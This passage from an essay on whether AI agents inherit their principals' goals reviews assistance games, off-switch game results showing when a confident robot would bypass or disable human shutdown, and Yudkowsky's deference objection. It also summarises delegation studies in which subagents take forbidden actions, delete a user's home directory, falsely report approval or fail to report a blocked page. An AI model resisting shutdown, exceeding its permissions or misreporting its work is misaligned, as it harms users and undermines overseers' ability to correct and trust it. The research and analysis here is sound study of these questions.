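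The objection has less force if the theory is meant as a guide for engineers. Creel points out that Cohen and Levesque intended their theory of intention as a specification for designing artificial agents, and that other researchers have applied it to industrial robots and to software for teams of agents. An engineer may decide that a program should adopt its user's goals, much as the designers of assistance games start from a machine whose objective is to satisfy a person's preferences. But the engineer still has to build a system that meets that specification, and then check that it pursues its user's actual goal.

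## Whether an AI system can be given its principal's goals

It is hard to check whether a program has adopted its user's goals, partly because people disagree about whether AI systems have goals or intentions at all.

### What it would take for an AI system to intend something

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to machines as well as people. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have served the agent just as well, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

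Leaving aside a refinement for outcomes that depend on chance, the condition is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_\pi}\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ is a policy it could have followed instead, and $U$ is its utility. The right-hand side is the utility the agent would expect from $\hat\pi$ if the outcomes $Y$ kept the values they have under $\pi$. The set $Y$ must also be as small as possible, which excludes side effects like the car.

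An observer can rarely see what the agent expects, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which the observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test gives the same result as the definition if the agent always finds the best policy, however its environment changes, and switches policy only when it gains by switching.

Researchers tried a test for intention on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned bananas first, it stopped hinting, but when the user mentioned apples, it carried on. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and didn't intend "apple".

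Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. They also concede that, by this test, a very broad range of systems have intentions. A thermostat would seem to pass, since it turns off the heating if the sun has already warmed the room.

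In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models have no intentions of their own. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of what a model's outputs are about. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and a program draws one of them. Keshet argues that this draw is not a choice because the model does not endorse the result and cannot answer for it. He concludes that language models make no commitments and that responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use them.

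Keshet's description of training covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers also have models produce answers and reward the better ones. Keshet could reply that the reward comes from outside too, but people also learn many of their goals from parents and teachers. His case has to rest on the claim that a person, unlike a model, can adopt such a goal as her own.

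Other recent work is also sceptical. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker's specific intentions are often needed to settle what words mean, even if the speaker can't articulate them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a theory on which a model's words can refer to the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if that theory is right, it doesn't show that the model acts intentionally, and the overview finds no strong evidence that it does.

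If Keshet is right, AI systems have no resolve, so they cannot take over a principal's. But a system whose behaviour reliably aims at some outcome could match the content of a principal's goal or track changes in it. Below, an AI system's "goal" means an outcome its behaviour reliably aims at.

### Copying the goal

The direct way to give a system a goal is to put the goal's content into it. A one-sentence prompt can do this, as the banana test shows, and so can training, without any instruction at the time. When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical attention, and they attribute that intention to its training to be helpful and harmless.

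Training can also give an AI system the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a video game, the player has to collect a coin that is normally at the far right of the level. Researchers trained an agent on the game and then put the coin in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that had trained with coins in many places went for the coin. The goal of the game was the same for both agents, but the first had learned a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training.

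Even a perfect copy goes out of date if the principal changes the goal and nobody updates the system, as with the scheduling agent's figure of 400.

### Pointing to whatever the principal wants

The alternative is to give the system a goal that refers to the principal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that watches its owner and learns that she wants coffee every morning. They write that "we don't want the robot to want coffee". It should want its owner to get what she wants, and become better at helping her as it learns what that is.

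They model this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. At each step both players see the state of the world $s$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and both receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

The parameter $\theta$ represents what the human wants, and only the human observes it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises them as it watches the human. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares this to telling an AI to maximise whatever is written in a sealed envelope, except that the envelope is a person's brain.

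Suppose the manager tells the scheduling agent only to fill Tuesday's evening session. He might want short appointments, which would reduce the list fastest, or he might want to see the patients who have waited longest. He gains 10 points if the agent chooses correctly and none if it doesn't. Asking him first loses him 1 point because of the delay.

| What the agent does | If he wants short appointments | If he wants the longest waits first | Expected value at 60/40 | Expected value at 95/5 |
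|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books short appointments | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Books the longest waits | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Asks, then books | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent does better to ask if it thinks there is a 60% chance that he wants short appointments, and to go ahead once it is more than 90% sure.

The game gives the manager and the agent the same reward. This is a stipulation about how to design a robot, so it can't show that a goal has passed from the manager to the agent. Only the agent has the 60% estimate, since the manager knows what he wants, and the plan of asking first is also the agent's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two players can play optimally with a strategy that depends only on the state of the world and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$.

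The game also changes how a principal should behave, because she can do better overall by doing her own part slightly worse if that shows the robot what she wants. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that started with no idea of her preferences and assumed she was acting as if alone would conclude that she probably liked paperclips much better, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

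A robot in an assistance game doesn't automatically track a change of mind, because $\theta$ is fixed from the start. If the director relaxed the target to 420, the robot would treat the new figure as evidence about what she had wanted all along. The designers would have to let $\theta$ change over time, or define it to include wants such as "400 until February and 420 after that".

### When the robot stops deferring

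In the clinic example, a confident agent stops asking because asking takes time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows that confidence can have the same effect even when asking takes no time. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the scheduling agent is considering moving 50 existing appointments to the evenings. This would be worth either 10 or −10 to the manager, and doing nothing is worth 0. The last column is for the case where the manager makes the wrong decision one time in twenty.

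| Agent's confidence that the move is good | Acts at once | Waits for a manager who is always right | Waits for a manager who is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The agent never loses by waiting for a manager who is always right, but it gains less as it becomes more confident, and nothing once it is certain. If the manager is sometimes wrong, an agent that is 99% sure does better to bypass him. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from their messages. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain.

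A robot shouldn't always let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrong to resist shutdown can be just as confident as one that is right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He thinks researchers should consider systems whose obedience depends on fewer things being correct, such as one small module that engineers have checked.

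Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a broader objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure what people want could instead resist being switched off, learn everything it can about their wishes, and then act on its conclusions. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI has somehow come to assume that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. It asks for the colour, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain only about the colour, so learning more didn't correct its mistaken assumption that people want paperclips.

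Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both 2016 papers, replies that an AI could be so sure of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. An AI that started with a wide range of possibilities would narrow them down gradually and ask permission along the way. He thinks people would probably be far better off with its help than without it, even if its final answer was slightly wrong and gave them 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop investigating when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that an AI following any rule people can currently write down would end up far from what they value.

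According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. The mathematics can't settle this because it assumes the robot's initial beliefs and its way of interpreting behaviour, both of which engineers have to build in. Pointing the robot to its principal's goal therefore depends on copying these into it correctly, and the CoinRun agent shows how training can fail at that.

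Even an AI that knows what the human wants may have reason to defer, because the human may know facts that it doesn't. For example, the manager might know that a doctor is about to resign. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can always defer to a fully informed and perfectly rational human, but need never defer if the AI is fully informed. According to the paper, simple ways of encouraging deference may backfire between these extremes.

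*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) examines how quickly a person can correct a confident robot. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape she wants, the next block must go at the side, while for the other shape it could go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts 70% sure that she wants the other shape. If it assumes that she is building as though alone, a block at the side lowers its confidence only to 54%, so it builds the wrong shape. She can't correct such a robot in time if it starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. A robot that expects her to choose moves partly to inform it will read the block at the side as a signal and build the right shape. In the kind of game the paper studies, this works whatever the robot believed at first. This reduces the danger of early overconfidence, but the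 right goal must still be among those the robot considers.

### Trying to do what somebody wants

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what you want it to do. An AI can meet this definition even if it is wrong about what its principal wants.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano considers an AI that tries to buy apples for somebody because it believes she wants them, when in fact she doesn't. The AI is trying to do what she wants on the *de dicto* reading of his definition, but not on the *de re* reading, because she doesn't want it to buy apples. Christiano uses the *de dicto* reading and counts the AI as aligned. He adds that an aligned AI would also try to do what she wants about clarifying her preferences, which might include asking her questions.

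Intent alignment doesn't require the principal's intention to pass to the AI. The manager intends to get the list down to 400, while an aligned scheduling agent would intend to do whatever the manager wants it to do. If it thinks he wants a list of 400, it will work towards that too. When it learns that he would now accept 420, its target changes but its broader intention stays the same. This is like the adopted goal with an escape clause, except that the agent doesn't have to adopt each new target separately.

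The definition doesn't specify why the AI is trying, so an employee who works only for his pay could satisfy it. It also doesn't specify how to determine what someone wants. An agent aligned with the manager could still fail the director.

### Two copies of one agent

Unlike a person, an AI agent is easy to copy. Suppose the scheduling agent hands work to an exact copy of itself, with the same model weights (the numbers learned in training) and the same context (its instructions and everything it has read or written during the task).

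| Meaning of "inherit" | At the moment of copying | Once the copies see different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing one mental state | Arguable, depending on what counts as the agent | Harder to defend, because the states now differ |
| Matching content | Yes, except for goals that refer to the agent itself | As long as the new inputs don't change the goal |
| Tracking | No, because nothing yet links the copies | Only if somebody passes each change to both |
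| Binding | Only if a rule extends the obligation to the copy | The same |

Whether the copies share one state depends on how we count agents. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) gives a proof that two copies with identical information are separate once they run on different physical systems, but the proof depends on the paper's definitions. If the agent is its weights, one agent seems to be running in two places. *How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that an agent with coherent goals may need more than weights, such as shared memory or a particular context.

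*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tells a model that an identical deployment exists elsewhere and asks whether it considers that deployment to be itself. It also asks whether the model would accept being shut down and replaced by an identical deployment or by an unrelated one. Earlier experiments in the paper found that models tend to protect whatever they identify with, so the answers could help predict how an agent will behave when it hands over work. But the answers can't show whether two copies have one intention, because two agents can agree that they think alike and still have separate intentions.

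The copy receives the goal, the plan and any reasons recorded in the context, which is a closer match in content than people can achieve. Roth compares taking up another person's decision to acting on one's own earlier decision, so the comparison fits the copy much better than it fitted the clinic manager.

Some goals change when an agent is copied. *How to Count AIs* discusses indexical goals, whose meaning depends on who has them. If an agent's goal is "keep myself running", its copy will have a goal with the same wording but will aim to keep the copy running, and neither has to care about the other.

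The match between the copies' goals can also be brief. If the manager tells one copy to prioritise short appointments, the other will carry on as before. Even with the same inputs, the copies may diverge, because a program usually draws their words at random and a different word early on can lead to a different plan. Goals that come from the weights should last longer than goals from the context, because the weights change only when somebody retrains the model.

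Copying therefore solves only part of the clinic's problem. A copy of the scheduling agent would have all the information the original had, so nothing would be lost between them. But nobody told the original about the inspection, so the copy would lack that information too. The copy would also have no authority of its own unless the clinic's permission covered it.

### Given a goal, but nobody's delegate

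Ferreira goes further than Milosevic and Rabhi allow, since he writes of autonomous agents pursuing goals "fully transferred" to them. He distinguishes these from delegated agents. According to Ferreira, an agent is a delegate if a principal holds a revocable mandate over it, regardless of where its goals came from. He classes a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous, and one that writes code for a developer as delegated.

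On Ferreira's account, having a principal's goal isn't enough to make an agent a delegate. If the clinic gave the scheduling agent the goal of a shorter list and then gave up all authority over the agent, the agent would keep the goal but stop being a delegate. A delegate also need not get its goal from its principal. An agent that already had this goal when the clinic took it on would become a delegate once it was working under the clinic's mandate.

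Ferreira doesn't explain what a full transfer consists of. He holds that a delegate forms its own intentions by translating its mandate, so he probably means that the content of a goal can pass to an agent, not that a mental state can. His paper reports no experiments, so it isn't evidence that anyone has managed such a transfer.

Oddly, under Ferreira's distinction, if the manager revokes the agent's mandate and it carries on booking patients, it has stopped deferring and so becomes autonomous by definition, even though it is still pursuing the goal he gave it. Revoking the mandate removes its authority to act for him but doesn't stop it. Ferreira therefore requires every agent, autonomous or delegated, to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

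## How much of a principal's intent survives the hand-over

When a delegate does something its principal didn't mean, one of three things has usually gone wrong. Part of what the principal intended may not have reached the delegate, as when the clinic's target of 400 was lost before it got to the second AI agent. The delegate may have known what the principal wanted but given it too little weight, as the scheduling agent would if it knew that urgent patients came first and still gave away their appointments to fill an evening session. Or the instruction may not have covered the case, as the director's target didn't cover what the manager should do if two doctors resigned. Studies of army exercises and tests of language models have compared what principals meant with what delegates did, but few clearly distinguish these failures.

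### Sixteen company commanders

In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) studied the commanders of four US Army battalions and the four company commanders under each. Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. He had a week to write his own order, including a statement of his intent, as Shattuck explains in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*. His company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief him on them.

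An investigator read the orders and wrote two unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies couldn't complete their mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then talked through their responses to the same events on video, and the battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his intent. This produced 32 episodes.

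| What counts as a match | Matches out of 32 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any response the battalion commander accepted | 17 | 53% |
| The same, minus three matches by coincidence | 14 | 44% |
| The same, minus three more that differed in substance | 11 | 34% |

In the three coincidental matches, the company commanders stayed where they were because they had misread the situation rather than understood the intent. In the other three disputed episodes, the battalion commanders accepted quite different responses because their subordinates were "thinking along the right lines".

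Shattuck and Woods's main result, 34%, is a rough figure. The 32 episodes came from only four battalions, and even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 52%. The researchers designed the surprises to make the written plan useless, so the result doesn't show how often officers follow ordinary orders correctly. The study also doesn't report how often two battalion commanders would have agreed with each other.

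The Canadian defence scientist Keith Stewart makes a more basic objection in *Mission Command* (2009), which is that the battalion commanders apparently judged whether a subordinate had chosen the action they had in mind, whereas an intent usually allows several. By that standard, if the director had pictured Saturday sessions and the manager chose evenings, he would not have matched her intent. Stewart suggests that the three responses "along the right lines" may have been within the commander's intent, and that some of the 15 rejected responses may have been too. If so, the true rate could be from 44% to 91%. He thinks that if the study were repeated in an army that treats intent as a boundary, commanders might accept responses that were rejected in this one.

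The misses had several causes. Unsuccessful company commanders generally didn't refer to the intent statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when an event nearby threatened the larger aim, so they had received the intent but didn't act on it. Shattuck adds that some disagreed with their battalion commander about what terms such as "delay" meant. Others made tactical mistakes, such as moving a unit when there was no time to do so, which a delegate can do even while understanding the principal perfectly. Company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. The length of service made no clear difference, although the sample was too small to rule one out.

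Principals sometimes leave their purpose out of the message, as the clinic director did when she didn't mention the inspection. Stewart reports that only eight of 35 intent statements from US Army exercises mentioned higher-level goals.

The three coincidences show that a delegate can do what the principal wanted without taking over any intent. The eleven genuine matches are better evidence that content passed from one officer to another, but they don't settle Roth's dispute with the individualists. Successful commanders mentioned the intent statement while thinking aloud, but we would expect that whether they acted on it directly or made a fresh decision.

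### Messages passed between language models

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the first. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses chains of language models to look for "attractors", properties that texts tend to acquire however they start. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models mainly translate a text repeatedly. This distorts the meaning, and using a greater variety of languages and models speeds up the distortion. Narrower prompts and less random word choice reduce it but don't remove it.

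These experiments show that repeated rewriting can change content even when nobody wants it to. But they are only indirect evidence about delegation, because a delegate has to act on a message and can often recover from a badly worded one.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a task closer to ordinary work. A technical report passes through AI agents playing an engineer, an advertising designer and a product manager, who turn it into an advertisement. GPT-5 compared the advertisement with the report and found drift for every product tested. But an advertisement is supposed to differ from a technical report, so the task itself may have required some of that drift.

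*EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents in business workflows, found that the agents usually preserved the scope of a task but dropped the manager's uncertainty. At the first hand-over, 137 of 146 summaries (93.8%) removed the manager's expression of uncertainty, whereas the scope of the task drifted in no more than 3.3% of cases at any hand-over. This would be like the director saying she thought the board had agreed to pay for overtime, and the scheduling agent being told only that the board had agreed.

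In one recorded run, the requirement for approval still appeared in two later messages, but the final version falsely stated that the work had been approved. The agent that sent the false claim had noticed earlier that the approval was missing. The requirement had survived several hand-overs but still did not control what the agent did.

### Whether a prohibition reaches the agent that acts

In July 2026, a user asked a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory. A subagent deleted most of the user's home directory instead. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to test whether limits on a task survive delegation.

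The researchers wrote 600 office tasks in which the user wants some work done but reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter when it also has a tool that would fax it. Nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it. They gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of two to eight peers, and to hierarchies in which one to three layers of supervisors divided up the work.

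Averaged over five models, single agents took a forbidden action in 0.4% of tasks, peer networks in 0.7%, and hierarchies in 11.7%, although hierarchies also completed more of the tasks (97.1%, against about 86%). Going from one layer of supervisors to three raised the rate of forbidden actions from 2.7% to 19.8%.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the supervisors, who restate the user's request before it reaches the agents with the tools. But judging by their own figures, content lost in the restating seems to explain only part of the problem. The table gives their results for hierarchies with three layers of supervisors, including one in which a strong model directed weaker workers.

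| Model | Tasks where the limit was weakened or missing for the acting agent | Tasks with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.3% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.2% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol directing Nano workers | 67.5% | 39.5% |

With Qwen3.7 Plus, agents broke the limit in 33.5% of tasks, but the limit had gone missing or become weaker in only 1.3%. Even if every such loss had led to a forbidden action, losses would explain few of the violations. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the agents that broke the limit had received it. An AI judge identified the losses, and it missed about one in six in a comparison with human labels, which is far too few to explain the difference.

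With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, supervisors lost or weakened the limit in half the tasks, but workers almost never did anything forbidden. When Sol supervised GPT-5.4 Nano workers instead, the workers took forbidden actions in 39.5% of tasks. The Sol workers were apparently cautious enough to respect limits that their supervisors hadn't passed on clearly. So neither compliance nor a violation proves whether a delegate received the principal's restrictions.

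Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, show how a restriction can be weakened by the time it reaches an agent. In one of their examples, a reviewer notices that a company can't share a document until its security team approves. The hand-over note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. When the note left the question of approval to the next agent, agents chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. After several rounds of summarising, the restriction was weakened or missing in 97.2% of notes, but agents chose a forbidden action in only 31.9% of runs.

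These percentages don't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed the hand-overs to put the restriction under pressure and told the receiving agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. The study is more useful for showing what fixes the problem. Sun and colleagues took 64 hand-over notes, ran each through two agents, and changed one thing at a time.

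| Change | Runs in which the agent recognised the restriction | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore the full restriction to the note | 99.2% | 0% |
| Leave the note alone but tell the agent to check for authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The full restriction instructed the agent to stop and specified what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. In a separate comparison, adding only the instruction to stop eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only a description of the missing requirement reduced them from 81.2% to 73.4%. The agents needed to know what the missing approval meant for their next step, which a fuller description of the problem didn't make clear.

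Information can also get lost on its way back to the principal. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one model has another look up a country's economic growth on the World Bank's website. The second model can't open the page because the site blocks automated visitors, but it doesn't report this, so the first keeps making the same request. The clinic would have a similar problem if the second AI agent's messages bounced and the agent reported only that nobody had replied.

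Teams of AI agents also fail in ways unrelated to hand-overs. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of such teams and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the results. An earlier version of the work covered 150 tasks, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problems. The catalogue helps engineers diagnose failures, but it doesn't estimate how often a principal's intent survives. The same is true of *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

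### Goals that fade after they arrive

A delegate can receive a goal intact and still stop pursuing it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents control of an investment fund in a simulated stock market. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and then exposed it to emails and news articles that favoured the other goal. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum) by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure.

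When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic prompt lowered them considerably. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this almost perfectly over more than 90,000 tokens (words or word fragments), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

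Distance alone didn't seem to cause the agents' drift, since filling the gap between the instruction and the later decisions with a single repeated token had little effect. Replacing an agent's own earlier replies with nonsense caused more drift. This suggests that the agents were partly copying the pattern of what they appeared to have done before, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

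This kind of copying matters for delegation because a delegate often takes over a record of someone else's work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, mostly from 2025. All except GPT-4o mini stuck to the goal of maximising profit for 30 rounds under pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept making the wrong kind of investment, even though they could still read the original instruction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal in this test, and only GPT-5.1 did so across all the trading tests.

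Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency department, where they were instructed to see insured patients first but pressured to treat the sickest first. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue was an easier task. A low drift score here means that a model followed its instructions, not necessarily that it behaved well.

Another of their experiments tested tracking. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its original instruction to make the goal minimising emissions. Standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The standard version of Claude matched the first goal well but didn't follow the change, much like the scheduling agent that still had the figure of 400 after the director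 relaxed it.

Arike and colleagues say they make no claims about the agents' internal states. A drift score measures what an agent does with its money, so it can show whether the agent's behaviour matches a goal or changes when the goal does. It can't show that the agent had an intention, let alone the principal's. The agents' own statements don't settle this either, though they generally agreed with the drift scores in the 2025 study.

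### The arithmetic of a chain

The calculation that gave the director a 73% chance of being right about three hand-overs also applies to constraints. If each hand-over keeps a constraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that the constraint survives $n$ hand-overs is $0.9^n$, or 35% after ten.

If survival at one hand-over isn't independent of survival at the next, the total surviving may be higher or lower than independence predicts. Suppose half of all constraints are simple enough to always survive, and the other half have an 80% chance of surviving each hand-over. Then 90% survive the first hand-over and about 76% survive three, compared with 73% if every constraint had an independent 90% chance each time. Fewer may survive if one agent softens a requirement into a suggestion, because the next may find it easier to drop. If the probability of survival fell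 from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.7, only about half of the constraints would survive all three hand-overs.

The results from Xu and colleagues also count against independence. With a 10% chance of loss at each of three hand-overs, about 37% of all losses would occur at the first. In their hierarchies with three layers of supervisors, 71.9% of losses occurred there. This may be because the first supervisor has to turn a whole request into separate instructions, while later ones mostly pass on instructions that are already short. If 90% of constraints survived the first hand-over and 99% survived each of the next two, about 88% would survive all three.

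If every delegate is given the original instruction, the last one no longer depends on the earlier ones to pass it on. If each has a 90% chance of taking in the original wording, the last one does too. But restating the instruction doesn't reduce the number of delegates that can ignore it. If any of three delegates could break the limit, and each independently respects it 90% of the time, the chance that all three do is back to 73%.

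Xu and colleagues tested two ways of enforcing the user's limits. In the first, a separate AI agent turned the original request into rules, and software checked every attempted action against them. This reduced forbidden actions for every combination of models and lowered task completion by an average of 1.6 percentage points. In the second, supervisors passed the rules down the chain and could tighten them but not loosen them. This stopped every forbidden action but also blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary actions that agents attempted, and task completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. The supervisors couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need to do, so they removed too many permissions.

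Even the first method is limited to what the user originally said. If it had turned the director's request into a set of rules, those rules would have protected urgent patients at every step, but they wouldn't have covered what the manager should do when the two doctors resigned.

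## Whether delegates decide for themselves, and who is to blame

When instructions don't cover a situation, a delegate has to make decisions that its principal never made. It is less clear whether a delegate decides anything when the instructions are complete. Someone who carries out an order exactly might intend the result himself, or might feel like someone else's tool. The difference seems to matter for blame, because those who give orders and those who carry them out often blame each other.

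### Instruments and followers

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who recruited volunteers in the early 1960s for what he described as a study of memory and learning. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the version Milgram reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

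Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) explains obedience by proposing that people can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes. They feel responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but not for its effects on other people. This is about as close as psychology comes to the literal reading of "inherit", in which the delegate decides nothing.

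Some of Milgram's variations fit this explanation. When the volunteer only read out the questions and someone else worked the switches, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Other variations are harder to explain this way. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed to the end, and some gave the weakest shock while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. Those who lied had evidently kept an intention of their own.

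Milgram also asked volunteers to divide responsibility among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Obedient and defiant volunteers both gave the experimenter about 38%. The obedient volunteers took less responsibility themselves (36%, against 48%), but they gave the difference to the learner. These figures don't support Milgram's theory that obedient volunteers hand their responsibility to the experimenter, since they should then have given him a larger share than the defiant volunteers did. The volunteers answered after the experiment, so they may have been justifying what they had done.

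The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that Milgram's volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals. They call this "engaged followership". Part of their evidence comes from the four set phrases the experimenter used when a volunteer hesitated. The second was "The experiment requires that you continue", and the last was "You have no other choice, you must go on". When Jerry Burger partially repeated the study, nobody who heard the last phrase carried on. This is weak evidence on its own, because only people who had already objected three times heard that phrase. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore ran a milder task, in which people chose insulting words to describe increasingly pleasant groups, and gave each person only one kind of phrase. The appeal to the needs of the experiment kept people going longer than the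 direct order did.

One difficulty for this account comes from recordings of what Milgram's volunteers said immediately after the experiment, which Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied. Obedient volunteers rarely said they had wanted to help science, and more often said they had trusted the experimenter not to let the learner come to real harm. This trust resembles Roth's entitlement to rely on a speaker's conclusion.

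On either account, the volunteers intended at least to press the switches. The accounts differ on whether the volunteers also adopted the experimenter's purpose, which should affect what they did when an order left a gap. An instrument would wait for further instructions, whereas an engaged follower would do whatever seemed likely to serve the goal. The clinic manager filled such a gap when he chose evening sessions. Milgram's volunteers had almost no gaps to fill because the experimenter had specified every step, so we can learn little from his experiments about delegates who have to plan.

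### How it feels to act under orders

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) studied how people experience following orders, without asking them to justify themselves. Volunteers worked in pairs. One had two keys, a harmless one and one that either took a small sum of money from her partner or gave her a painful but tolerable electric shock. The two took turns in these roles. In some rounds the volunteer with the keys chose freely which to press, and in others the experimenter stood beside her and told her which to press.

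Each key press produced a tone a fraction of a second later, and the volunteer estimated the delay. People usually judge the delay between an action and its effect to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when someone else moves their finger. Psychologists call this intentional binding and use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of making something happen. Volunteers judged the delay to be tens of milliseconds longer when they were following orders, and their brains' electrical response to the tone was weaker. Caspar and colleagues suggest that acting under orders may feel closer to a passive movement than a freely chosen action does.

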